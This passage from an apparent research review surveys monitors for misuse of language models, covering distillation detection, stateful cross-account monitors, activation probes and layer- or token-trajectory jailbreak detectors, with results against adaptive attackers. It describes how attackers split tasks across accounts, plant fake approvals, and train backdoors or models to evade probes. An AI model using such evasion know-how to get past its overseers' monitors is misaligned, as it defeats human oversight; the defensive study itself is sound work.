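Liu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, though only in one pairing, where the goal was to copy a model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative. The attacker chose requests that kept the MMD low or that lay close to normal traffic. When the attacker's requests made up 5% of the traffic, these strategies cut the detection rate from 84% to 70% and 78% respectively. At 10% or more, the detector still flagged every window. Both strategies also lowered the stolen model's accuracy,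 from 76.4% to about 67%. Since guessing gives about 50% on this task, the attacker lost roughly a third of the stolen model's advantage over guessing. Defenders hope that evasion will weaken an attack in this way, but Liu and colleagues acknowledged that a stronger attacker, who paraphrased requests or chose from a larger supply, might avoid this loss.

### Linking requests across accounts

Monitoring all traffic in one window dilutes a small attack, and monitoring each account in a separate window misses an attack spread across many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, group requests by content instead. Their monitor is stateful, meaning that it keeps a memory of earlier requests from all users.

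The researchers first built an attack like the one in Anthropic's espionage case. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, split a hacking exercise into small jobs that looked like ordinary engineering and gave each job to a stronger model, GPT-5.2, in a fresh conversation. The open model solved between 37% and 40% of the exercises this way, compared with none on its own. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

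The stateful monitor starts with the same kind of check, in which a language model scores each request for suspiciousness from 0 to 1. It then embeds the request and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar requests from any account. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries. If their scores add up to more than a threshold, or the new request is fairly suspicious itself, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request. Comparing a request with a few cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation, and about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

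Unlike the maximum mean discrepancy test, this monitor does not calculate how often chance would produce a given score. Brown and colleagues tuned its thresholds on separate data and measured the false positive rate as the share of normal conversations in which the monitor refused something. They hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many normal conversations, mostly from coding agents, and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of the campaign's harmful requests.

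| Normal conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Normal conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, lower thresholds | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 times as much normal traffic as harmful traffic, the single-conversation monitor also reached 85% recall, but only by refusing 9.01% of normal conversations. The stateful monitor caught campaigns about 30% earlier as well. Linking accounts clearly helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. In one test stream of 27,200 normal conversations, refusing 1.47% means interrupting 400. A large provider probably has far more than 100 normal conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage shrinks as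 normal traffic grows.

The researchers also let six people with full knowledge of the monitor attack successive versions of it for two months. The testers made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user identities. They could delay the review by varying their wording, which scattered one attack over several neighbouring clusters. In response, the researchers had the monitor consult a set of related clusters rather than only the nearest. Some testers planted fake approvals to mislead the reviewing model, and the monitor caught 82% of the sessions where they tried this.

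The researchers designed the monitor for attacks split across accounts, and were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. The testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt, even after switching accounts, so the evidence against them accumulated. Adaptive attackers face this difficulty because they need many similar attempts to find a prompt that works. A filter that makes each attempt less likely to succeed should therefore make a stateful monitor more effective too, because the attacker has to make more attempts. Brown and colleagues concluded that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the pieces of an attack can still hide the evidence and complete part of a task.

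### Finding out what changed

When an alarm covers a window of 1,500 requests, an analyst has to read all of them to find what triggered it. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a test that compares the activations a batch of prompts produces inside the model with those from an attack-free reference. The test gives an anomaly score and identifies which features of the activations account for the difference, so an analyst could start with the requests that score highest on those features.

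The word "adaptive" in the title describes the test, which searches for features that differ instead of relying on a fixed rule that new attacks could get around. A search through enough features will find some that differ by chance, so the threshold has to account for the search. The paper's case for testing batches rests partly on a 2026 finding by Davies and colleagues that automated attacks can evade even the strongest monitors of single interactions by repeatedly revising a prompt.

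On a dataset of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. It also separated the jailbreaks into direct requests and scaffolded ones, which surround the request with other material. The two groups lie at nearly right angles in activation space, so a monitor that measured only one direction would barely respond to attacks along the other. Harmless prompts split the same way, so a shift along one of these directions might mean only that people have started to phrase their requests differently, and someone still has to read the prompts to find out.

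### Slow attackers and ordinary changes

Under the dilution formula, attackers are harder to detect if they send requests slowly or spread them out, and they can spread them across more than one company. The NSA, CISA and the FBI warn in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (2026) that these campaigns use several providers and platforms to avoid detection at any single point. Some requests go through resellers whose systems automatically obscure the users' details. Each provider then has only part of the pattern, which is one reason Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud companies.

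Going slowly is more practical for some attackers than for others. Distillers need many answers, and they want them from the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A distiller who waited 400 days would be copying an outdated model. Someone who needs a single harmful answer can wait, and may never send enough requests to form a pattern.

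Normal traffic also changes, which is a harder problem for the defender. Students have exams, a company launches a product built on the model, or a prompt becomes popular on social media. A two-sample test detects differences of any kind, including these, and becomes more sensitive as the windows grow. With a million requests, four standard errors is only 0.004 standard deviations. New customers whose requests lay two standard deviations from the old average would shift the average by that much if they sent just 0.2% of the traffic.

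Larger windows cannot solve this. Suppose the normal average itself moves from day to day, with a standard deviation of s. The strength of the attacker's signal is then

e × d / √(1/n + s²)

and however large n becomes, the signal can never exceed e × d / s. If s is 0.02 and d is 2, an attacker with 1% of the traffic never produces more than one standard error. To produce four, the attacker would need a 4% share. The 40,000 requests calculated earlier are enough only if normal traffic is perfectly stable. Defenders should therefore build the reference distribution by comparing normal windows from different days, so that it includes ordinary changes. This raises the threshold and makes small attacks harder to detect.

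*Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) proposes a narrower test, which scores each case by how unusual it is and raises an alarm only if the new data contain meaningfully more unusual cases than the reference data. It should ignore most harmless changes, such as a rise in a common type of request. But it could also miss distillation prompts like the one Anthropic published, because each is an ordinary request.

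The defender can also keep the reference up to date, but then the attacker's requests may get into it. Liu and colleagues found that when attack requests made up 1% of the reference, the detection rate for windows with a 5% attack share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the reference, the rate fell to 0.3% because those windows now matched the reference, and the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows because they no longer matched it. An attacker could exploit this by increasing their traffic slowly as the reference is updated.

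False alarms about groups of accounts can also affect many people at once. OpenAI bans whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 新智元. Earlier that month, *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, collected complaints from users who had suddenly lost access to ChatGPT. Access to many of the affected accounts had been shared or resold, but some users said they had only ever used theirs personally. Nobody has verified these complaints, and OpenAI had not explained the bans when that article appeared. Wrongful bans are plausible, though, because resellers mix attackers with ordinary customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other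 customers.

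## What can be read from activity inside the model?

Even when a harmful request leaves no pattern in the traffic, the model has to process it, and whoever runs the model can record the resulting activations. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't record them, so it depends on the provider to monitor them.

Defenders use recorded activations in two ways. An anomaly detector learns only from normal activations and flags anything far from them. It can therefore, in principle, catch new kinds of attack, but it also flags unusual requests that are harmless and misses attacks whose activations look normal. A probe learns whatever separates labelled attacks from labelled normal requests. It can ignore requests that are unusual but harmless, but it needs many good labels and may miss attacks that differ from its training examples.

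### Distance from normal

Many anomaly detectors use the Mahalanobis distance, which Liu and colleagues also tried on incoming requests. For a list of activations x, it is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where μ is the average of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If there are only two numbers, x and y, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ, the formula becomes

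d = √[(x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)]

Suppose ρ is 0.9, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. Request A produces (2, 2) and request B produces (2, −2). Each number is two standard deviations from its average, and both points are 2.83 from the centre in ordinary distance. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.05 for A and 8.94 for B, because B breaks the usual relation between the two numbers. If normal values follow a bell curve, about 12% of normal requests have a larger Mahalanobis distance than A, and practically none have a larger one than B.

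A real layer is much larger. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, produces 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred examples. One solution is to keep only the directions in which the activations vary most and apply the full formula to those, as *TrajGuard* (2026) does. Another is to ignore the correlations and divide each number by its own standard deviation. This is much easier to compute, but it gives A and B the same distance, 2.83.

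### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. If it trains only on normal activations, it should rebuild normal ones well and unusual ones badly, so the defender can use the reconstruction error as an anomaly score:

error(x) = ‖x − rebuilt x‖²

In the two-number example, the simplest autoencoder would keep only the average of x and y and use it as the rebuilt value of both. It rebuilds A with an error of 0. For B the average is 0, so it rebuilds (0, 0) and the error is 8. It would also rebuild (20, 20) with an error of 0, although no normal request comes near that point. The Mahalanobis distance there is 20.5, so the two methods can give opposite results for the same request.

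The evidence on how well these methods work for language models is mixed. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites a benchmark of seven kinds of misaligned behaviour in which the Mahalanobis distance was the strongest baseline overall. But in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and on autoencoders did little better than chance at spotting backdoor triggers, even when the backdoor worked reliably. The paper's own method, which takes a different approach, spotted them almost perfectly. All the activation-based detectors did worse when the backdoor's training included a penalty for making triggered activations distinguishable from normal ones.

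Designers can improve detection by using knowledge about attacks to choose what to measure. *Revisiting JBShield* proposes a detector that applies the Mahalanobis distance only to signals connected with the model's tendency to refuse, taken from several layers and tokens. This makes the detector more sensitive to jailbreaks, but it no longer tests for unusual activity in general.

### Scoring each layer

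An attack may be obvious at one layer but invisible at another, so many detectors score each layer separately and then combine the scores. The scores first need a common scale, because a score of 50 might be ordinary at one layer and extreme at the next. *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) does this for image classifiers by converting each layer's score into a p-value.

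At each layer, their detector finds the k reference images whose activations are closest to those of the new image and counts how many belong to each class. It then compares each count kᵢ with πᵢ, the share that is normal for images that the network puts in the same class:

T = Σ kᵢ log(kᵢ / kπᵢ)

Suppose the network classifies an image as a 1, and such images normally have nine 1s and one 7 among their ten nearest neighbours. If the new image has the same mix, T is 0. If it has four 1s and six 7s, T is 4 × log(4/9) + 6 × log(6), or about 7.5. The detector compares T with its values for normal images to get a p-value for each layer, combines these p-values and repeats the calculation for the other classes. A 7 altered to pass for a 1 should look unusual for a 1 but typical for a 7, and the final score is high when both are true.

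The method needed no attacks for training, and it beat five earlier detectors in almost all tests on manipulated images. Raghuram and colleagues also tested it against an adaptive attacker who knew everything about the classifier and part of the detector's design, and who altered the image until its neighbours came from the wrong class. On photographs of house numbers, a rival detector based on logits did better against this attack by one measure. However, the attack targets neighbour counts rather than logits, so this result is weak evidence that the rival is robust, and Hosseini and colleagues had already broken it with an attack designed for it.

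### A detector for inconsistent layers

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, combined layer-wise scoring with reconstruction. They trained small networks on normal images to rebuild the activations of earlier layers from those of the last intermediate layer. For layer k, the error is

eₖ = ‖zₖ − Rₖ(z_L)‖²

where zₖ is the actual activation, z_L is the activation at the last intermediate layer and Rₖ is the network that does the rebuilding. Manipulated images often leave the early layers largely intact and change the deeper ones sharply. If the early layers still fit a cat while the last one fits a dog, the network rebuilds the early layers of a dog and the error is large.

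The detector looks for errors that are both large and concentrated in a few layers. An experiment checked whether attacks produce this pattern by measuring how much a change to an image grew from layer to layer. Harmless changes such as cropping exceeded the normal growth at some layer in 3.6% of cases, and attacks did so in 87.5%. The detector combines its error score with a second score, which measures how easily the classifier's answer changes under mild transformations of the image.

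The combined score had an AUROC above 0.95 against five standard attacks on small colour photographs. Yun and colleagues reported robust accuracy for attackers who knew the detector, meaning the share of correctly classified images for which the attacker failed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. The detection threshold allowed 5% false positives.

| Attack | Largest change to a pixel | Robust accuracy |
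|---|---|---|
| Queries the classifier and ignores the detector | 3% | 97.6% |
| Orthogonal-PGD, a standard attack on detectors | 1% | 75.4% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | 3% | 33.7% |
| Directly lowers the detector's combined score | 3% | 20.7–23.4% |

The attacker in the first row also had less access to the classifier, so knowing the detector explains only part of the drop. Even so, attackers who targeted the combined score beat the whole system on more than three quarters of the images.

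Evading this detector conflicts with fooling the classifier, but an attacker can still do both. In 99.8% of 1,000 successful attacks, the small change that would most increase the classifier's error partly opposed the one that would most reduce the reconstruction score. No such consistent conflict appeared between evading the reconstruction score and evading the second score, which may help explain why using both scores did not stop the attacker.

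Robust accuracy rose to about 93% when the detector was used with a classifier trained to resist manipulated images. The classifier probably accounts for most of the gain, because a rival detector, BEYOND, improved just as much with the same kind of classifier, from 19% to 93% at a looser threshold.

### Layers of a language model

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) presents a layer-wise detector that needs only 200 normal examples. Before the model has written anything, the detector measures how much the activations at the prompt's last token change from each layer to the next. For each layer, it calculates a simplified Mahalanobis distance for this change, ignoring correlations. It then rescales these distances and combines them with the full Mahalanobis formula. The full formula is feasible at this stage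 because there is only one number per layer, 28 to 48 in total, though the covariance estimate still has to be stabilised.

The method was tested on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in the early layers, prompt injections in the middle layers and backdoors mostly in the later half, so a detector that monitored only one depth would have been poorly placed for at least some of these attacks. The combined score caught 92–100% of a well-known family of role-playing jailbreaks and every prompt injection written as ordinary text. When the injected text was malicious code and the task was to answer questions about code, detection on Llama-3 fell to 43%, presumably because code is not unusual in that task.

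For backdoors, the detector missed an average of under 1% of triggered prompts on two models, 6.8% on a third and 9.4% on Llama-3. The last two averages each include a backdoored model that misbehaved even without its trigger. The detector missed about 77% of triggered prompts in those cases because it had already recorded the bad behaviour as normal.

The researchers then let an attacker with full knowledge of the detector train a backdoor to keep the combined score low. The weight in the table is how strongly the training penalised a high score.

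| Weight on evasion | BadNet backdoor undetected | Sleeper backdoor undetected | VPI backdoor undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 4% | 76.5% |

A version of the detector that scored only one layer let through between 35% and 98.5%, so scoring all layers made evasion harder, but not impossible. A defender who had stopped testing at a weight of 2 would have thought the VPI backdoor was always detectable. Min and colleagues tested one model and one type of bad behaviour, and did not test adaptive jailbreaks or prompt injections.

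The detector's main practical problem is false alarms. The target false positive rate was 10%, but the actual rate was 12–16% in the backdoor tests and up to 22% in the jailbreak tests. At these rates, a service with a million normal requests a day would block more than 100,000 of them. The 200 examples also have to match the intended use, since a general set did not work for email or questions about code.

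Training on labelled attacks can make a detector much better. LLMScan, which is trained this way, had an average AUROC on the jailbreaks 0.16 higher than the layer-wise detector on Llama-3, though only 0.03 higher on the largest model. But LLMScan needs new labelled examples for every combination of model and attack.

### How a probe works

A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. For d activations h₁ to h_d, the score is

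s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and the probability of harm is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the labelled attacks and low for the normal examples.

Suppose the attacks in the training data all resemble request B from the earlier example, at (2, −2). A probe might learn the weights 1 and −1 and a constant of −2. This gives B a score of 2, or a probability of 88%. A, at (2, 2), gets −2, or 12%. But a request at (20, 20) also gets −2, even though it is far outside the normal range, because the probe uses only the difference between the two numbers.

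A language model produces new activations at every token, so the defender also has to turn many token scores into one decision. Suppose a 100-token reply contains a harmful passage of five tokens that each score 0.9, while the other tokens each score 0.02. The average is 0.064, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.9. Using the maximum catches short harmful passages in long texts, but a single stray token can set off a false alarm. A moving average over five tokens is a compromise. It still reaches 0.9 for the harmful passage, but a lone token with a score of 0.9 raises it only to about 0.2.

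More elaborate probes learn which tokens to emphasise. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's probe uses a moving average, while Google DeepMind's takes the highest of several weighted averages. A model trained against a probe can sometimes learn to evade it, depending partly on the probe's design. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that models learned to evade probes that averaged over tokens but mostly failed against those that used the maximum or a learned weighting.

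Labelling data is a bigger burden than computing power. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) used about 45,000 normal and 20,000 malicious examples for a detector that checks, at each layer, how many of an input's nearest neighbours are attacks. They chose thresholds that flagged at most 0.1% of normal inputs in their validation data, but one version flagged 0.5% on new text. To move the detector to another model, they had to record new reference activations, and results were much better when they also adjusted the threshold.

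### The Iris Cyber Probe

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI presented in November 2026, is a recent test of how far labels can take a probe. It monitors Beam, the company's model with 501 billion parameters, for help with hacking. The probe itself has only 349,697 parameters. At each token it reads 5,120 activations from one layer and compresses them to 64 numbers, which it uses to update a memory of 128 numbers:

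new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new content

Here g lies between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, and the probe calculates both g and the new content from the current token. The score therefore depends on the whole conversation so far. This is useful when a request, such as one to delete files, is harmful only because of something the user wrote earlier.

The training data contained over a million chunks of conversation, each a single request, action or explanation. The conversations came from real use, outside suppliers and an automated attacker. A language model labelled each chunk by working through a long list of policy questions. The researchers compared the probe with text monitors, which are language models that read each chunk along with the preceding conversation. They set every monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set,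 then tested them all on 6,282 new conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks found | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations found | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Text monitor (Kimi K3) | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The probe's large lead on chunks almost disappears for whole conversations. The average harmful conversation contained nearly nine harmful chunks, and a monitor needs to find only one of them to flag the conversation. The text monitor therefore does almost as well at this setting if the provider only wants to review suspicious conversations afterwards. Finding the right chunk matters more if the provider wants to interrupt the model at the right moment. The probe's first alarm came during or before the first harmful chunk in about two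 thirds of the harmful conversations. At a stricter threshold, meant to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe was clearly ahead on whole conversations too. It found 80.2% of the harmful ones, and the text monitor found 64.9%.

The probe also flagged more harmless chunks, which accounts for part of its lead. But it still led when Alfano and colleagues compared the monitors across all thresholds with a false positive rate below 10%. The probe scored 0.884 and Kimi K3 scored 0.781, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the probe's false alarms on chunks came from harmful conversations. The researchers read some of these chunks, and many appeared to be harmful and wrongly labeled as harmless.

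The same process labelled the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures how well the probe reproduces that process's judgements. The text monitors had the written policy but no such training. On single requests from an outside benchmark, where the probe couldn't benefit from familiar material in the same way, the text monitors did slightly better at low false positive rates. When trained only on the automated attacker's conversations, the probe scored 0.698 on the other sources, compared with 0.836 after training on a mixture.

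The probe raised few false alarms in ordinary use. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, though Kimi K3, which scored whole sessions, flagged only 0.03%. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%.

### Replayed attacks

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to elicit 88 harmful behaviours from Beam, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The researchers ran the successful attacks through the probe and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the response. The probe flagged 1,195, mostly before the answer began. That left 87 successes in 15,507 attempts, an estimated attack success rate of 0.56%.

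Shade had adapted to Beam's own safeguards but received no feedback from the probe, so it was a static attacker relative to the probe. The recordings contain attacks that worked against Beam alone, and Shade had no reason to prefer ones that also kept the probe's score low. In a new attack with the probe running, Shade would see which attempts the probe blocked, drop those approaches and develop variants of the ones that got through. It could also use everything in the recordings, so a capable attacker with the same number of attempts should reach at least 0.56%, and possibly much more.

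The 0.56% is also a rate per attempt, whereas an attacker usually needs only one success. Shade made about 176 attempts per behaviour, and for 16 of the 88 behaviours (18%) at least one successful attack escaped the probe, even though Shade ignored the probe. This is still a large improvement on the 77 behaviours that Shade elicited without the probe.

On the other hand, a fresh attacker would have to get past both Beam's refusals and the probe with the same prompt, which might take many more attempts or produce worse answers. A replay can't measure these effects either; only a new run of Shade with the probe switched on could.

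## What does the path of a decision show that a snapshot does not?

A probe that reads one layer at one token takes a snapshot of the model. A path can be unusual even when every point on it is ordinary. For example, a request might look harmful at one layer and harmless at the next, while normal requests look the same at both.

A monitor can follow the path of a decision through the model's layers, the tokens of an answer or the turns of a task. An attacker has to do something different to evade detection in each case.

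| Path | What the attacker has to keep normal | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, for one input | The activations at every layer the monitor reads, up to 32 in Llama-2-7B | One pass through the model, a fraction of a second |
| Tokens of one answer | The model's internal activity while it writes the harmful content | The whole answer, often hundreds of tokens |
| Turns of a conversation or actions in a task | The messages, tool calls and results, taken together | The whole task, from minutes to weeks |

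The attacker also has more control over the path across a conversation than over the path across the model's layers. A prompt fixes what happens across the layers, so an attacker who gets any of it wrong has to start again with a new prompt. In a conversation, the attacker can read each reply and adjust the next message.

### Layers: Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

Researchers tried this on image classifiers before language models. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) treats a network as moving an image through space step by step, with images of the same class following similar paths. A manipulated image starts close to the original but has to end up among images of another class, so at some layer it must move differently from the original. The detector records how far and in what direction each block of layers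 moves the image, and it learns from labelled attacks which movements are suspicious.

In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) track how a prompt's activations change across a language model's layers. Their method needs no examples of jailbreaks. They reason that a jailbreak is a harmful request wrapped in other text, so its activations may resemble those of harmful requests at some layers and those of harmless requests at others. With one family of jailbreaks, the activations were most like those of harmful requests around layers 16 to 20 and became more like those of harmless ones after about layer 22.

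To use Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), the defender first builds a bank of 800 harmless and 800 openly harmful prompts. A quarter of the harmless prompts sound dangerous, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. The defender runs each prompt through the model and records every layer's activations at the last token.

At each layer, the detector sorts the 1,600 stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt. It then finds the ten nearest harmless prompts and averages their positions in the list. If the ten nearest prompts of any kind are all harmless, they occupy positions 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If 20 harmful prompts are closer than any harmless one, the ten nearest harmless prompts occupy positions 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. An ordinary prompt might stay near 5.5 at every layer, while a jailbreak might rise to 25.5 in the middle layers and then fall again.

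An outlier detector called an isolation forest then scores this list of numbers. It splits the data at random values until each path is separated from the rest, and unusual paths need fewer splits. The forest trains only on the paths of harmless prompts, and the defender sets the threshold so that a chosen share of these paths, such as 5%, score above it. The harmful prompts in the bank still affect the scores because they determine the positions.

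The forest treats the layers as separate columns and does not use their order, so the forest would work just as well if the layers were shuffled the same way for every prompt. MTK therefore gets its advantage from using many layers together, and it does not model how one layer leads to the next.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. Its average AUROC was 0.940, and it scored highest of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. Their headline result, a true positive rate of 95% at a false positive rate of 5%, comes from one model, Llama-2-7B, and one attack, GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text that makes the model comply. In the same test, MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. But the bank contained prompts from the same benchmark, and the researchers had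 left out those that the model refused, which were probably the hardest.

MTK is much weaker when false alarms have to be rare. Against GCG, it caught 74% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% and 19% at 0.1%. For a service with 100 attacks among a million daily requests, the 0.1% setting would produce about 1,019 alarms a day, of which 19 would be real attacks.

The results also depend on the settings. On three of the attacks, the average AUROC was 0.938 with the default settings, 0.838 with a bank a quarter of the size and 0.814 with a different standard outlier detector. Larger banks also did slightly worse than the default. If the researchers chose the defaults using these same attacks, some of MTK's lead over other methods may come from tuning.

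### An attack aimed at each detector

Zhang and colleagues also modified GCG to attack MTK and four rival detectors, each with its own version. The search minimised

(1 − λ) × (distance from a successful jailbreak) + λ × (visibility to the detector)

where λ sets how much the attacker cares about evasion. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector caught and the share of attempts that both jailbroke the model and escaped detection.

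| Detector | Llama-2-7B, caught | Llama-2-7B, succeeded undetected | Vicuna-7B, caught | Vicuna-7B, succeeded undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations align with a single direction associated with refusal, and an attacker can reduce that alignment. The version Zhang and colleagues tested failed even though it measured this same alignment in each of layers 16 to 29, which contradicts their explanation that it failed because it monitored a single layer.

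The comparison probably makes MTK look stronger than it is, because MTK's own designers built the attack on it and had to attack it indirectly. A small change in the activations usually leaves the sorted list unchanged, so the search has no direction to follow. The designers therefore had the search reduce the average distance to the harmless prompts and increase the average distance to the harmful ones. But MTK's score depends on which prompts are nearest, which the average distance does not always reflect. An attacker who can run the detector could instead generate many variants of a prompt and keep the ones with the lowest anomaly scores.

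In these tests, the attacker had to give up some jailbreak success to evade detection. Across 27 combinations of goal and λ on Llama-2, no attack succeeded undetected more than 19% of the time. One combination cut the detection rate to 29%, but only 21% of its attempts jailbroke the model. The results are noisy, though. For the attack in the table, the detection rate varied between 71% and 95% as λ increased, with no clear trend.

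Both models in the table date from 2023, so the numbers may not hold for current models. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak among the harmless prompts at every layer. Kaya and colleagues had already made attacks that matched normal images at every layer of a classifier. A more ambitious attacker could try to reproduce the whole distribution of normal paths.

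### Tokens: watching the answer take shape

An attacker can hide a jailbreak's purpose in the prompt, but the model still has to write the harmful answer, and *TrajGuard* relies on this. At the end of a jailbreak prompt, the model's activations often overlapped with those of normal prompts, but they drifted towards those of harmful requests as the model wrote. On average, Llama-2-7B wrote more than 37 tokens before it crossed the threshold, while Vicuna-7B crossed it almost immediately.

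At each token, TrajGuard reads eight layers and computes

risk = distance from normal prompts − distance from harmful prompts

using a version of the Mahalanobis distance. It averages the result over the layers and the last eight tokens, leaving out extreme values, and then smooths it:

new score = α × current risk + (1 − α) × old score

If α is 0.1, a single reading of 10 raises the score from 0 to 1, and the effect then fades. If the reading stays at 10, the score reaches 6.5 after ten tokens. A sustained drift therefore raises the score much more than a single odd word does. When the score exceeds the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the answer and uses a language model to check whether the prompt and the text so far are harmful. If the model classifies them as harmless, TrajGuard resets the score and the answer continues.

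The tests covered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve kinds of attack, and another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. For most kinds of attack, TrajGuard stepped in after 18 to 33 tokens on average, roughly a sentence or two. It took longest, about 86 tokens or a short paragraph, to stop an attack that nests the request inside layers of fiction.

Without a defence, 65% of the attacks succeeded on average. TrajGuard reduced this to 5%, and Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screened only the prompts, reduced it to 8%. The two differed more in false alarms. On Vicuna, TrajGuard flagged none of 200 ordinary requests. The model already refused 37% of 250 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. TrajGuard raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, and Qwen3Guard raised it by 12.4.

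Most of that precision comes from the judge. Across both sets of requests, the full system added 1.0 percentage point to the false positive rate, while a version without the judge added 18.4 points. TrajGuard called the judge about 0.06 times per ordinary request and 0.47 times per sensitive one, so the path alone is more useful for deciding which requests to check closely than which to block.

Encrypted requests were harder to stop. The model has to decode them to answer, which should reveal their meaning in the activations, but their success rate on Llama-2 fell only from 16% to 10%. *TrajGuard* does not test an attacker who knows the defence and has full access to the model, and describes this as an open problem. By default the judge is the model under attack, so a prompt that gets the model to answer might also get it to approve the answer.

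### An entropy signal that needs time

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, follow a different signal through the answer. For each token, a language model spreads its attention over the earlier tokens, giving each a weight. The entropy of these weights measures how widely the attention is spread:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log K

where pᵢ is the weight on token i and K is the number of tokens. With four tokens and equal weights, H is 1. With weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is about 0.12.

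Some ordinary prompts also produce high values because they spread the model's attention widely, so the method subtracts the entropy measured at the end of the prompt. It rescales the difference and accumulates it over the answer with the same kind of smoothing as TrajGuard. It then uses the total to weaken or reverse part of the model's internal computation, without raising an alarm. On Llama-3.1-8B, this increased the share of jailbreaks that failed from 38.1% to 97.0%, while refusals of harmless requests about sensitive subjects fell from 5.6% to 1.4%.

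Dang and colleagues then removed one component of the method at a time, and the results are some of the clearest evidence that a path shows more than a snapshot. Without accumulation over tokens, the method still stopped 94.0% of jailbreaks, but the model refused 83.4% of harmless requests. Without the comparison with the prompt, the model refused 77.8% of harmless requests. A single reading was enough to stop attacks but not to distinguish them from harmless requests. These figures measure the effect of interfering with the model, not the false positive rates of an alarm.

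Normal answers can also cause a sustained rise in entropy, so Dang and colleagues use the total only to set how strongly to intervene, not to label harm. They leave adaptive attackers and multi-turn attacks to future work.

A monitor can classify complete answers accurately and still raise the alarm late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) measured both accuracy and earliness for failures that happen without an attacker. On one model, an entropy-based alarm had an AUROC of 0.997 for classifying complete responses but scored 0.155 out of 1 for early detection. A probe with nearly the same AUROC scored 0.750 for early detection. Both had false alarm rates of about 11%. The early detection score is more relevant for a monitor meant to interrupt an answer.

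### Turns: adding up weak evidence

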